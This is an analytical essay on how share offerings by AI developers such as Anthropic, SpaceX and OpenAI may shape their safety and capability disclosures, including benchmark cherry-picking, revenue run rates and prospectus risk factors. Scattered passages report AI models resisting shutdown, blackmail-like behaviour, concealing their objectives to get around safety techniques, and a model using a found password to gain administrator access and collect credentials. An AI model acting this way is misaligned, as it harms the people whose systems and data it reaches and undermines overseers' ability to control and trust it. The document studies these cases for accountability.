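Incidents that only the developer knows about are therefore a better test of whether share sales encourage silence. Outsiders would need to know when staff first noticed each incident and when the developer published it. They could then check whether the delay grows as an offering approaches and shrinks once insiders have sold. Neither OpenAI's disclosure deadlines nor Anthropic's plan for regular reports on model behaviour existed before the summer of 2026, so there is no earlier record for comparison.

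## Overstating capability and growth

Before a share sale, a company can also publish more good news than usual. This does not prove exaggeration, because a company that is doing well has more good news to publish. Accounting researchers have therefore examined how share prices moved afterwards.

### Publicity before seasoned offerings

*Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) studied seasoned offerings by 41 small industrial companies in 1992. It sorted the companies' announcements by type and rated how optimistic they were. The companies began to publish much more about six months before the offering, especially information that managers had the most discretion over. The increase tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling. The companies did not publish more forecasts, which securities law discouraged before an offering.

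Share prices rose before the offering whether or not a company had increased its publicity. When companies that had kept their publicity steady announced the offering, their shares fell only slightly and then performed normally. Shares of companies that had greatly increased their publicity fell much further and kept falling. If the extra publicity had contained real information, those prices should have held up. Lang and Lundholm concluded that the publicity may have been hype, which investors only partly corrected for before they bought the new shares.

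But a company chooses both when to sell shares and how much to publish. Managers who think their shares are overpriced have a reason to sell, and the price would later fall even if their press releases were accurate. This explanation is hard to rule out with only 41 companies.

Shroff, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, got around this problem by studying a 2005 reform in which the SEC relaxed the rules on what companies may say before an offering. They matched the company behind each of 792 seasoned offerings from 2003 to 2008 with a similar company that was not selling shares. After the reform, companies issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in the 90 days before they filed for an offering. This only brought them back to their usual level, because under the old rules they had cut back before offerings.

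Shroff and colleagues counted an announcement as good news if the company's shares beat the market over the three days around it. The proportion of good news rose after the reform. If companies were exaggerating, those with the most good news should have had the worst returns over the next 18 months, but they found no such link. Investors also seemed better informed. Analysts' profit forecasts became about 15% more accurate, and the part of trading costs that reflects fear of better-informed traders fell by about 17%. Share prices usually drop 2% to 3% when a company announces a seasoned offering, and this drop shrank by about 0.7 percentage points.

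The timing supports the view that the reform caused these changes. The reform let large, well-known companies speak freely until they filed, but gave smaller ones clear protection only until 30 days before filing. The smaller companies' extra announcements stopped at that point, and so did the improvement in their trading costs.

The evidence against hype is weaker. Shroff and colleagues warn that their test could have missed it because share returns are noisy and the sample was small. Investors may also have corrected for exaggeration as soon as they heard about the offering, so there would be no later fall in the share price to detect.

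Each study could be right about its own period. Shroff and colleagues cite their own related work, which found hype before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 but not after it. However, *A Game of Disclosing “Other Events”*, a study of voluntary press releases in general, found that the price gains from these releases later reversed completely. The initial price response was stronger for non-financial claims that were hard to verify. Claims about what an AI model can do are often of this kind, so the reassuring results for forecasts and ordinary press releases may not apply to them.

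### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer can inflate its benchmark results by choosing which scores to publish, even though scores look easy to verify. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 1,200, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten scores will average about 1,215, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score. The developer can publish the highest score without saying anything false.

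| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best score (standard deviations) | Error if one standard deviation is 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Readers who knew how many versions the developer had tested could subtract the error, but developers rarely tell them.

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of their models there and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained that the leaderboard showed its models to voters too rarely.

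To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, as in the table.

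The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. In one passage, Singh and colleagues say testing ten versions added about 100 points in their simulation, but in another they say 20 versions added about 50. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. But a company about to price its shares benefits even if the inflated score lasts only a few weeks.

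Some of the gain from testing many versions is real. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may reflect quality. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. Customers benefit too, as long as the developer releases the version that earned the score.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, which ranks models by user votes. This put it just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The score came from a version optimised for conversation. The version Meta released ranked only 32nd a few days later, as The Decoder (2025) reported, although the differences between models' scores were often small. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it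 clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Meta had been publicly traded for years, so competition alone can evidently push a developer to fudge results, and an IPO would add to the temptation.

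The platform, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the score of a model tested before release remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the developer breaks that commitment. These rules should make the Llama 4 episode harder to repeat. But developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena shares those results only with them, so readers still cannot tell how many versions a developer tested to get a preliminary score.

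### Multiplying one month by twelve

Growing companies often publish an annualized revenue "run rate", which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose a company's revenue is $80 million in every month of the year except March, when a customer pays for a one-off project and revenue reaches $120 million. The company's March run rate is $1.44 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $1 billion.

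A company can also choose which month's revenue to announce, which allows the same selection effect as on the leaderboard. If monthly revenue varies randomly around a steady level, with a standard deviation of 10%, the best month of the year will on average be about 16% above that level.

Accounting standards determine when a sale counts towards audited revenue, but they do not define run rate, so companies can calculate it in different ways. Some may include only subscriptions, for example, while others may add usage fees that customers could stop paying next month.

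Even audited revenue can be hard to compare across companies. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model and the provider keeps $20, the developer might record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, or just $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic reports the larger, gross figure, which makes its revenue look higher than that of companies reporting the net figure.

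Futurum also reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. If sales grew throughout 2025, the company's revenue for that year was below $9 billion. Anyone who mistook the May run rate for actual annual revenue would have overestimated the 2025 total at least fivefold.

The May run rate, though, turned out to be too low as a guide to the following months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to about $67 billion a year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the run rate also made it tempting to extrapolate from the spring's growth, and investors who did so would have been disappointed. At that pace, the run rate would have passed $100 billion by mid-August.

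### Companies that claimed AI they did not have

American authorities have acted against several companies for false claims about AI. In March 2024, the SEC found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had falsely claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. Delphia made the claims to attract clients rather than to sell its own shares. It paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

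Presto Automation, then a listed company, sold a voice-ordering system for drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had claimed the system eliminated human order-taking, although people had to step in on most orders. Presto had also failed to disclose that another company owned the speech recognition technology in its early units. Presto settled and paid no penalty.

Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million from investors by saying that its AI could complete online purchases. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, alleging that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. Nate had run out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving its investors with almost nothing.

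Investigators could check these claims by counting the orders people had handled or by asking to see the algorithm. Frontier developers do have the AI they advertise, and their claims are mostly about how well it performs against rivals' models or what it will be able to do in a few years. A similar investigation would rarely prove such claims false. Meta's Llama 4 score is closer to the older cases, because outsiders could compare the tested version with the one Meta released.

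### SpaceX's promotion of its listing

Companies are usually cautious about public statements around an IPO, because the law restricts promotion during the quiet period. The Information reported that SpaceX was less cautious. Musk discussed plans for data centres in space on a podcast in February, after saying he had to be careful when discussing companies that might go public. On June 4, a week before the company priced its shares, SpaceX streamed an interview with him at a JPMorgan Chase event for wealthy clients. Its IPO website also linked to a video interview with the chief financial officer.

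The prospectus was promotional too. In it, SpaceX called its potential market the largest "in human history". Jay Ritter, a finance professor who has studied IPOs for decades, told The Information that he could not think of another case of such grandiose statements. SpaceX put the market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI, according to Fortune (2026).

A potential market is the total that all sellers might earn, so the estimate could be right even if SpaceX captured almost none of it. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI unit, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. At that rate, the unit would bring in about $1 a year for every $8,000 of the AI market SpaceX described. Investors could therefore learn very little from the market estimate about what SpaceX would earn.

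SpaceX's prospectus also left out some relevant details about a data centre it was renting to Anthropic. The rent was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*, or $45 billion over three years. In late May, after the prospectus was public, Musk posted that the deal guaranteed SpaceX only 180 days of revenue, about $7.4 billion. His post, made during the quiet period, gave investors important bad news, which SpaceX then added to the prospectus.

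Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a complaint about the filing by SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares. SpaceX did not mention in its amended filing of June 3 that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. Their departure matters to anyone judging whether the company can build the models it promises.

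### Capability claims in the prospectuses

The SpaceX prospectus described Grok as "among the fastest-advancing frontier models", according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). This describes how quickly Grok is improving, not how good it is. A model whose score on an independent test rises from 20 to 40 has advanced faster than one that goes from 60 to 70 over the same period, but it is still much worse. To check the claim, investors would need scores on the same test for successive models from each developer. A single leaderboard ranking would not be enough. The claim is even harder to disprove because "among" leaves open how many models are advancing faster than Grok.

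Sales did not suggest that Grok was catching up. Fortune reported that 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users paid for it, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. Only 3% of businesses used xAI's products, according to the adoption tracker Ramp. People may also choose a chatbot for its price, reputation or convenience, so these figures do not show that Grok performed badly on tests.

SpaceX also made a forecast that nobody could test before buying the shares. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX expected the next Grok to have "multiple trillions of parameters" and called this a "step change" in its reasoning and intelligence. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Investors can check the count later if SpaceX publishes it, but more parameters do not guarantee a more capable model.

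Anthropic's central claim is also about the future. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A high score on today's benchmarks would be only weak evidence that the plan will succeed.

Outsiders can use Anthropic's safety policy to check later statements about this plan. Anthropic raised the policy's automated-research threshold in July, so it can report faster progress to investors before the same progress calls for more caution under the policy. Outsiders should therefore compare what Anthropic tells shareholders about automated research with what it writes in its risk reports.

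## Warnings in the prospectus

A prospectus contains bold claims about a company, but also a list of what could ruin it, called the risk factors. The company has a reason to sound gloomier in this list than it would elsewhere, because a warning protects it if things go wrong.

### Why an offering adds warnings

Investors who lose money on new shares can sue over a serious risk that the prospectus left out. Their case is much weaker if the company described the risk before they bought.

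Suppose a company is selling $80 billion of shares, and warning of some disaster would lower the offer price by 0.1%, costing it $80 million. If it doesn't warn and the disaster happens, shareholders will win $10 billion in court. At a 2% chance of disaster, silence has an expected cost of $200 million, so the company should warn. At 0.5%, the expected cost is $50 million, so silence is cheaper. But buyers expect a long list of dangers in every prospectus, so most warnings probably lower the price by much less than 0.1%. That gives lawyers little reason to leave out even remote risks.

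Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, studied American annual reports from before and after 2005, when the SEC began requiring them to include risk factors. While disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to face lawsuits disclosed more risk factors, revised the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. Other companies caught up once disclosure became compulsory. This fits the idea that the threat of lawsuits leads companies to give warnings, and here it also seems to have improved them.

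Companies can also benefit legally from padding their risk warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that courts and SEC staff were less likely to fault longer risk factors with more boilerplate (stock wording that would suit almost any company).

### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that risk factors vary with the risks companies face, which suggests they are more than legal padding. Riskier companies disclosed more, and companies gave more space to the kinds of risk that affected them most. Investors also seemed to use the information when they valued the shares.

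*Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) found that when a company's annual report discussed risk more than the year before, its share price became more volatile, trading increased, and analysts disagreed more in their revised forecasts. Investors seem to take added warnings as news that the company is riskier. The link was weaker for changes specific to one company than for changes across its industry, which may mean that much of what individual companies add is boilerplate.

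Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how specific the risk factors in companies' annual reports were. Their software counted names, places, dates and amounts, and divided the count by the total number of words. "A security incident could harm our reputation" would score zero, while "On March 3, intruders copied 40,000 customer records from our Dublin office" has four specific words out of twelve. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better. But it is easier for companies to be specific when they have something definite to report, so making vague companies add names and numbers might help investors less.

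These studies cover annual reports, but there is similar evidence on prospectuses. In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses*, Hanley and Hoberg (2010) separated the text that a company's prospectus shared with other recent offerings from the text unique to that company. Companies with more unique text set more accurate offer prices, so their shares rose less on the first day of trading.

AI has only recently become a common subject of these warnings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American-listed companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies most often cited legal and competitive risks, and many of their warnings were generic or included little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Most of these companies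 use AI rather than train frontier models, so their warnings are a low standard for judging Anthropic's.

### Warning that something could happen when it already has

A warning can mislead investors if it presents a past event as only a possibility. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed private profile data to outside app developers since 2015. Staff warned internally that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described security failures as things that could happen. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October.

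Shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that they had a plausible case, even though Google had already fixed the flaw. The court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

Facebook similarly kept warning in its annual reports that outsiders *could* misuse its users' data after learning in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. The company paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over these statements, without admitting or denying them. In 2023, the same appeals court allowed a separate shareholder suit to go ahead, although Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet harmed its business when it wrote the warnings. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without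 deciding the question.

Another American appeals court disagreed in a 2015 case about drug residues in chicken that Yum! Brands' restaurants sold in China. It thought reasonable investors would read risk factors as statements about the future, and would not infer from them that nothing had gone wrong yet.

In both the Google and Facebook cases, staff knew about the problem while the company was calling it hypothetical. AI developers, however, may not know what their models have done. Anthropic did not notice its January break-in for about seven months, so if it had filed its prospectus in July, it could have sincerely described such an incident as hypothetical. A company selling new shares can be liable even for errors it didn't know about, which gives it some reason to search its records before filing.

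### How long Anthropic's warnings are

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk factors in Anthropic's filing at about 69,800 words. Meta's ran to 15,600 words when it listed as Facebook in 2012, and those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400. Few people think quantum computers might wipe out humanity, so fear of AI probably explains only part of the length. Anthropic also had to explain an unusual governance structure and hundreds of billions of dollars of computing commitments. The finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

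Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risk factors, which make up 28% of its length. SpaceX's shorter filing has 38 pages, or about 15%, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

A long prospectus can make changes as well as facts hard to find. Anthropic kept amending the filing until the day before it set the share price, when it submitted *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A reader who had spent five hours on the October version would have had to compare it with the later ones to find any new warnings.

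### What Anthropic told buyers about its models

The most quoted warning is that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the full sentence, in which Anthropic limits the warning to systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, and attributes the concern to people "within our organization" as well as to researchers, regulators and others. Although alarming, the sentence has no names, dates or amounts, so it would score close to zero on Hope and colleagues' measure.

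Other passages are more informative because they describe what has already happened. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also said its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. By saying that these things had already happened, Anthropic avoided the mistake Alphabet and Facebook had made. Mills reports a similar admission that AI models, including Anthropic's own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

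Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to tell whether its models are safe. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure their alignment. The models also write much of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment. The results in a system card could therefore look better than the truth even if nobody at the company wanted them to.

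Anthropic also acknowledged that safeguards might lag behind what its models can do. Mills points to the tension between this and the filing's statement that the company's success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Investors want Anthropic to advance quickly, which makes it harder for its safety measures to keep up.

Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so much of the loss could fall on people other than its investors. Suppose an accident caused $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted the company, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and the victims or governments would bear the remaining $3.5 trillion. If the chance of such an accident were 1%, the expected harm would be $50 billion, but the shares would be worth only $15 billion less.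 Even perfectly informed investors who cared only about money would therefore take into account less than a third of the expected harm.

Investors take into account an even smaller share of the harm from human extinction. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so the risk is hardly a reason to buy a supermarket's shares instead of Anthropic's. A company can therefore warn of extinction without lowering its offer price much, and a warning that its next model will be six months late might lower the price more.

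*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that the filing includes harms to the public only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti found one mention of overreliance on AI and none of workers losing their skills. Risk factors are meant to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so this narrow focus is normal. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must also consider the people its conduct affects, and it says so on the filing's cover.

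### SpaceX's warnings about Grok

SpaceX's best-known warning about AI concerned sexually explicit content from Grok, as *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* reported. This risk is much narrower than the one in Anthropic's warning, which was about faults that Anthropic might be unable to detect. SpaceX could remove most of the Grok risk by switching off or restricting features that xAI chose to offer.

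Investors could also estimate the cost more easily. Users had used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people around the turn of the year, and regulators in several countries had opened investigations before SpaceX filed. Investors could ask how large the possible fines were and how much revenue the features brought in. If the prospectus had said only that Grok *could* generate such images, it would have given investors less information than newspapers had already published.

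Investors also learn little about how xAI tests Grok from a warning about what Grok produces. If the former xAI engineer Devin Kim is right that his supervisor rejected safeguards for Grok, xAI's management was partly responsible for Grok's harmful output, and investors should expect later models to produce more of it.

### The break-ins in the prospectus and the safety assessment

By late October, Anthropic had described its four hacking incidents both publicly and in the filing. According to Mills, the company wrote there that in one case the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. This account is specific and not presented as hypothetical, but Anthropic had little to lose by including it, because it had already published the incidents.

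The two accounts differ more in how they interpret the models' behaviour. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Its September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, also found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but judged the behaviour reckless and misaligned.

These statements are compatible. A delivery driver who speeds past a school to arrive on time is only doing the assigned task and isn't hiding anything, but the employer should still be worried. In the passage Mills describes, Anthropic gave investors the reassuring part of its finding but left out the judgement that made the finding worrying.

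Elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic warned that increasingly autonomous systems "could" take harmful actions independently and at scale because of misalignment or other faults. According to its own September assessment, misaligned models had already taken harmful actions, though only in a few cases. A court would probably not treat this as a repeat of the Facebook case, since the filing disclosed the break-ins and the assessment had been public for almost seven weeks. But an investor would have had to connect the incidents with the general warning to see that part of what it described had already happened.

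### Extinction in the filing and in public

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the next day that Coxon was right. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) compared their statements with the filing Anthropic was about to make. The table also includes a September forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Ortutay reported.

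| Subject | Public statement in September | Anthropic's filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone; over 10% likely within the decade | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about existential risk; the sentence gives no probability |
| Readiness | Hubinger: no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |
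| Speed | Amodei: in 6 to 12 months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures |
| Current models | Hubinger: low risk | The most capable models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons |

The filing's warnings about extinction and readiness are weaker than Hubinger's. The phrase "Concerns have been raised" leaves unclear whether the company shares those concerns, while Hubinger wrote "we". The filing also warns that the company's safety measures may fall behind, which is less serious than having no plan, as Hubinger, its head of alignment science, says is the case. But the filing is at least as blunt about current models as Hubinger was.

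Anthropic had some good reasons to leave out his 10%. It was one employee's judgement about an unprecedented event, and colleagues may have had very different estimates. Directors who sign a prospectus would find any single number hard to defend. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The directors could still have told investors that senior staff gave estimates of this size.

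Semafor found the problem strange enough to draft its own mock risk factor in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in terms of regulation, reputational damage and legal liability, rather than in Hubinger's terms.

The prediction in State of AI was about half right. Anthropic discussed existential risk and wrote directly about AI acting against people's intentions, but it often described the consequences as harm to its own business, as predicted. For example, it warned that fast progress could outrun its safety measures and make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. It also said a serious accident at another developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Any risk factor has to explain why investors might lose money, so this wording is weak evidence that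 the company was trying to hide the larger danger.

### Candour without commitment

Mills calls the filing an unusually candid warning, and much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic admitted failures that most companies would prefer not to discuss, and some of its warnings were about the consequences of its own honesty. It told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. It also warned that its views on safety could bring political backlash or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company would have less reason to list its statements about danger as a risk if they were simply good advertising.

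Mowshowitz reads the same filing much more critically. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In his view, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as routine, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does.

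The two readings mostly concern different parts of the filing. Anthropic was candid about what its models had done and about the weaknesses of its safeguards, but much more guarded about how likely its leaders thought a catastrophe was. Neither kind of statement obliges the company to act, since a risk factor only describes a danger.

One later warning does refer to a commitment. On November 2, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Buyers learned this 16 days before the company set its price. This warning is more useful than a general one about fast progress because buyers could look up the definition, and the consequences of meeting it, in the policy.

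But in July Anthropic had made that definition harder to meet, and meeting it does not require the company to slow down if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Investors could therefore read the added sentence as a warning about runaway AI or as evidence that Anthropic's plan to automate its research was working.

The warnings did not stop investors from buying. Anthropic sold its shares for more than the top of its first price range, after weeks of headlines about extinction. Many buyers had probably heard such warnings from the company for years and already taken them into account. Others may have thought that their choice of shares would not matter if AI destroyed humanity.

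## Comparing AI developers that listed with those that did not

Researchers can't observe what a developer would have published without a share offering. To study whether an offering changes safety reporting, they can instead look at what other developers published over the same months. In 2026 Anthropic and SpaceX listed, OpenAI prepared to list and then held off, and Google and Meta had already been publicly traded for years.

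### Counting changes in safety reporting

Researchers can count four outcomes without having to judge how good a safety report is.

| Outcome | What can distort the count |
| --- | --- |
| Days from a model's release to its system card | A developer can publish a thin card on time and fill it in later |
| Tests in the previous card that the new one omits | A developer may drop a test because its models now always pass, or may only have renamed it |
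| Outside evaluators named in the card | Three evaluators with two days each may learn less than one with a month |
| Days from discovering an incident to disclosing it | The count starts late if nobody was monitoring the model |

If these counts get worse during an offering, the offering may not be the cause, since the whole industry may be rushing. The usual remedy is to subtract the change at comparison companies, a method called difference-in-differences:

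effect = (L₂ − L₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

L₁ and L₂ are the listing developer's averages before and during its offering. C₁ and C₂ are the comparison developers' averages over the same two periods.

In a hypothetical example, a developer publishes system cards an average of 3 days after release before its offering and 12 days after release during it. Over the same period, the average for developers that did not list rises from 5 days to 9. The estimated effect of the offering is (12 − 3) − (9 − 5) = 5 days. Looking only at the listing developer would give 9 days, and comparing it with the others only during the offering would give 3.

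The estimate is right only if the listing developer would also have slowed down by 4 days without an offering. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee they would have kept doing so. Researchers also have to decide when the offering period begins. If they started Anthropic's period at its public filing in October, they would count almost five months of preparation as "before", which could hide much of the effect.

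Chance could also produce an apparent effect. If each of the four averages comes from five releases, and delays have a standard deviation of 8 days, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 days, so an apparent effect of 5 days could easily be noise. Researchers would need about 41 releases per average to reduce the standard error to 2.5 days.

### What outsiders can count so far

The table gives the counts for 2026, plus some from 2025 for outside testing. Researchers could fill most of the cells marked "not counted" by going through dated public documents.

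| Developer | Release to system card | Time for outside testers | Discovery of a break-in to disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (listed November) | Not counted | Not counted | 6 days for three incidents; 9 to 39 for a fourth |
| SpaceX (listed June) | Not counted | Not counted | No comparable break-in reported |
| OpenAI (postponed) | 0 days for GPT-6 Astra | 3 weeks, 2 weeks and 8 days for three models | 1 day |
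| Google (long listed) | Not counted | Not counted | About 50 days |
| Meta (long listed) | Not counted | Not counted | About 7 to 14 days |

These figures are not enough to calculate an effect. There are no disclosure times from an earlier period to subtract, and a single model's system card is little evidence of OpenAI's usual delay. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3, the day it released Astra. But on September 29 it added an appendix to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). A careful count would include both dates.

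Earlier trends matter when judging whether an offering shortened outside testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in July 2025 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. All three tests took place before OpenAI filed its draft in June, so critics might be wrong to blame the offering if the next model got five days. The three periods may not amount to a decline, because the evaluators and the kinds of test differed.

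The period before the listings is better documented. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Researchers could match these to system cards but would have to add xAI's models themselves. The dataset averages about 12 releases per company per year, too few to reach 41 within one offering period.

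To find dropped tests, researchers need to compare each new card with the same developer's last one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed documents from all five developers and found large differences in scope and structure. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, while Meta's for Llama 4 prominently featured the model's environmental footprint. Comparing the number of tests across developers would partly measure these differences in format.

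*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored what twelve companies promised to publish about their evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest at 77%, while OpenAI got 64% and Google DeepMind 43%. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Repeating this exercise in 2027 would take fairly little work, but it would measure promises rather than conduct, and Anthropic's score could fall the furthest because it started highest.

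### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. Konduparty relayed a Reuters report that the company might list as early as September, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. On September 12, *Fortune* published an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026. He said that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said that there was a lot of safety and alignment work to do and that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

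Ma notes that *The New York Times* reported on June 25 that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. OpenAI's models did not attack Hugging Face until July, which suggests that safety was not the main reason for the timing. A top consideration in June was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its listing and then quickly tumbled. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, tied the timing to growth rather than safety, telling staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

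Altman ruled out listing OpenAI that year while it was still possible. Anthropic took 21 weeks between its draft and public filings, and at that pace OpenAI could have filed publicly in November and listed before the end of the year. But his conditions for listing later were vague. He said OpenAI would go public when the business was ready and the time was right for society, which gives outsiders no safety milestone to check.

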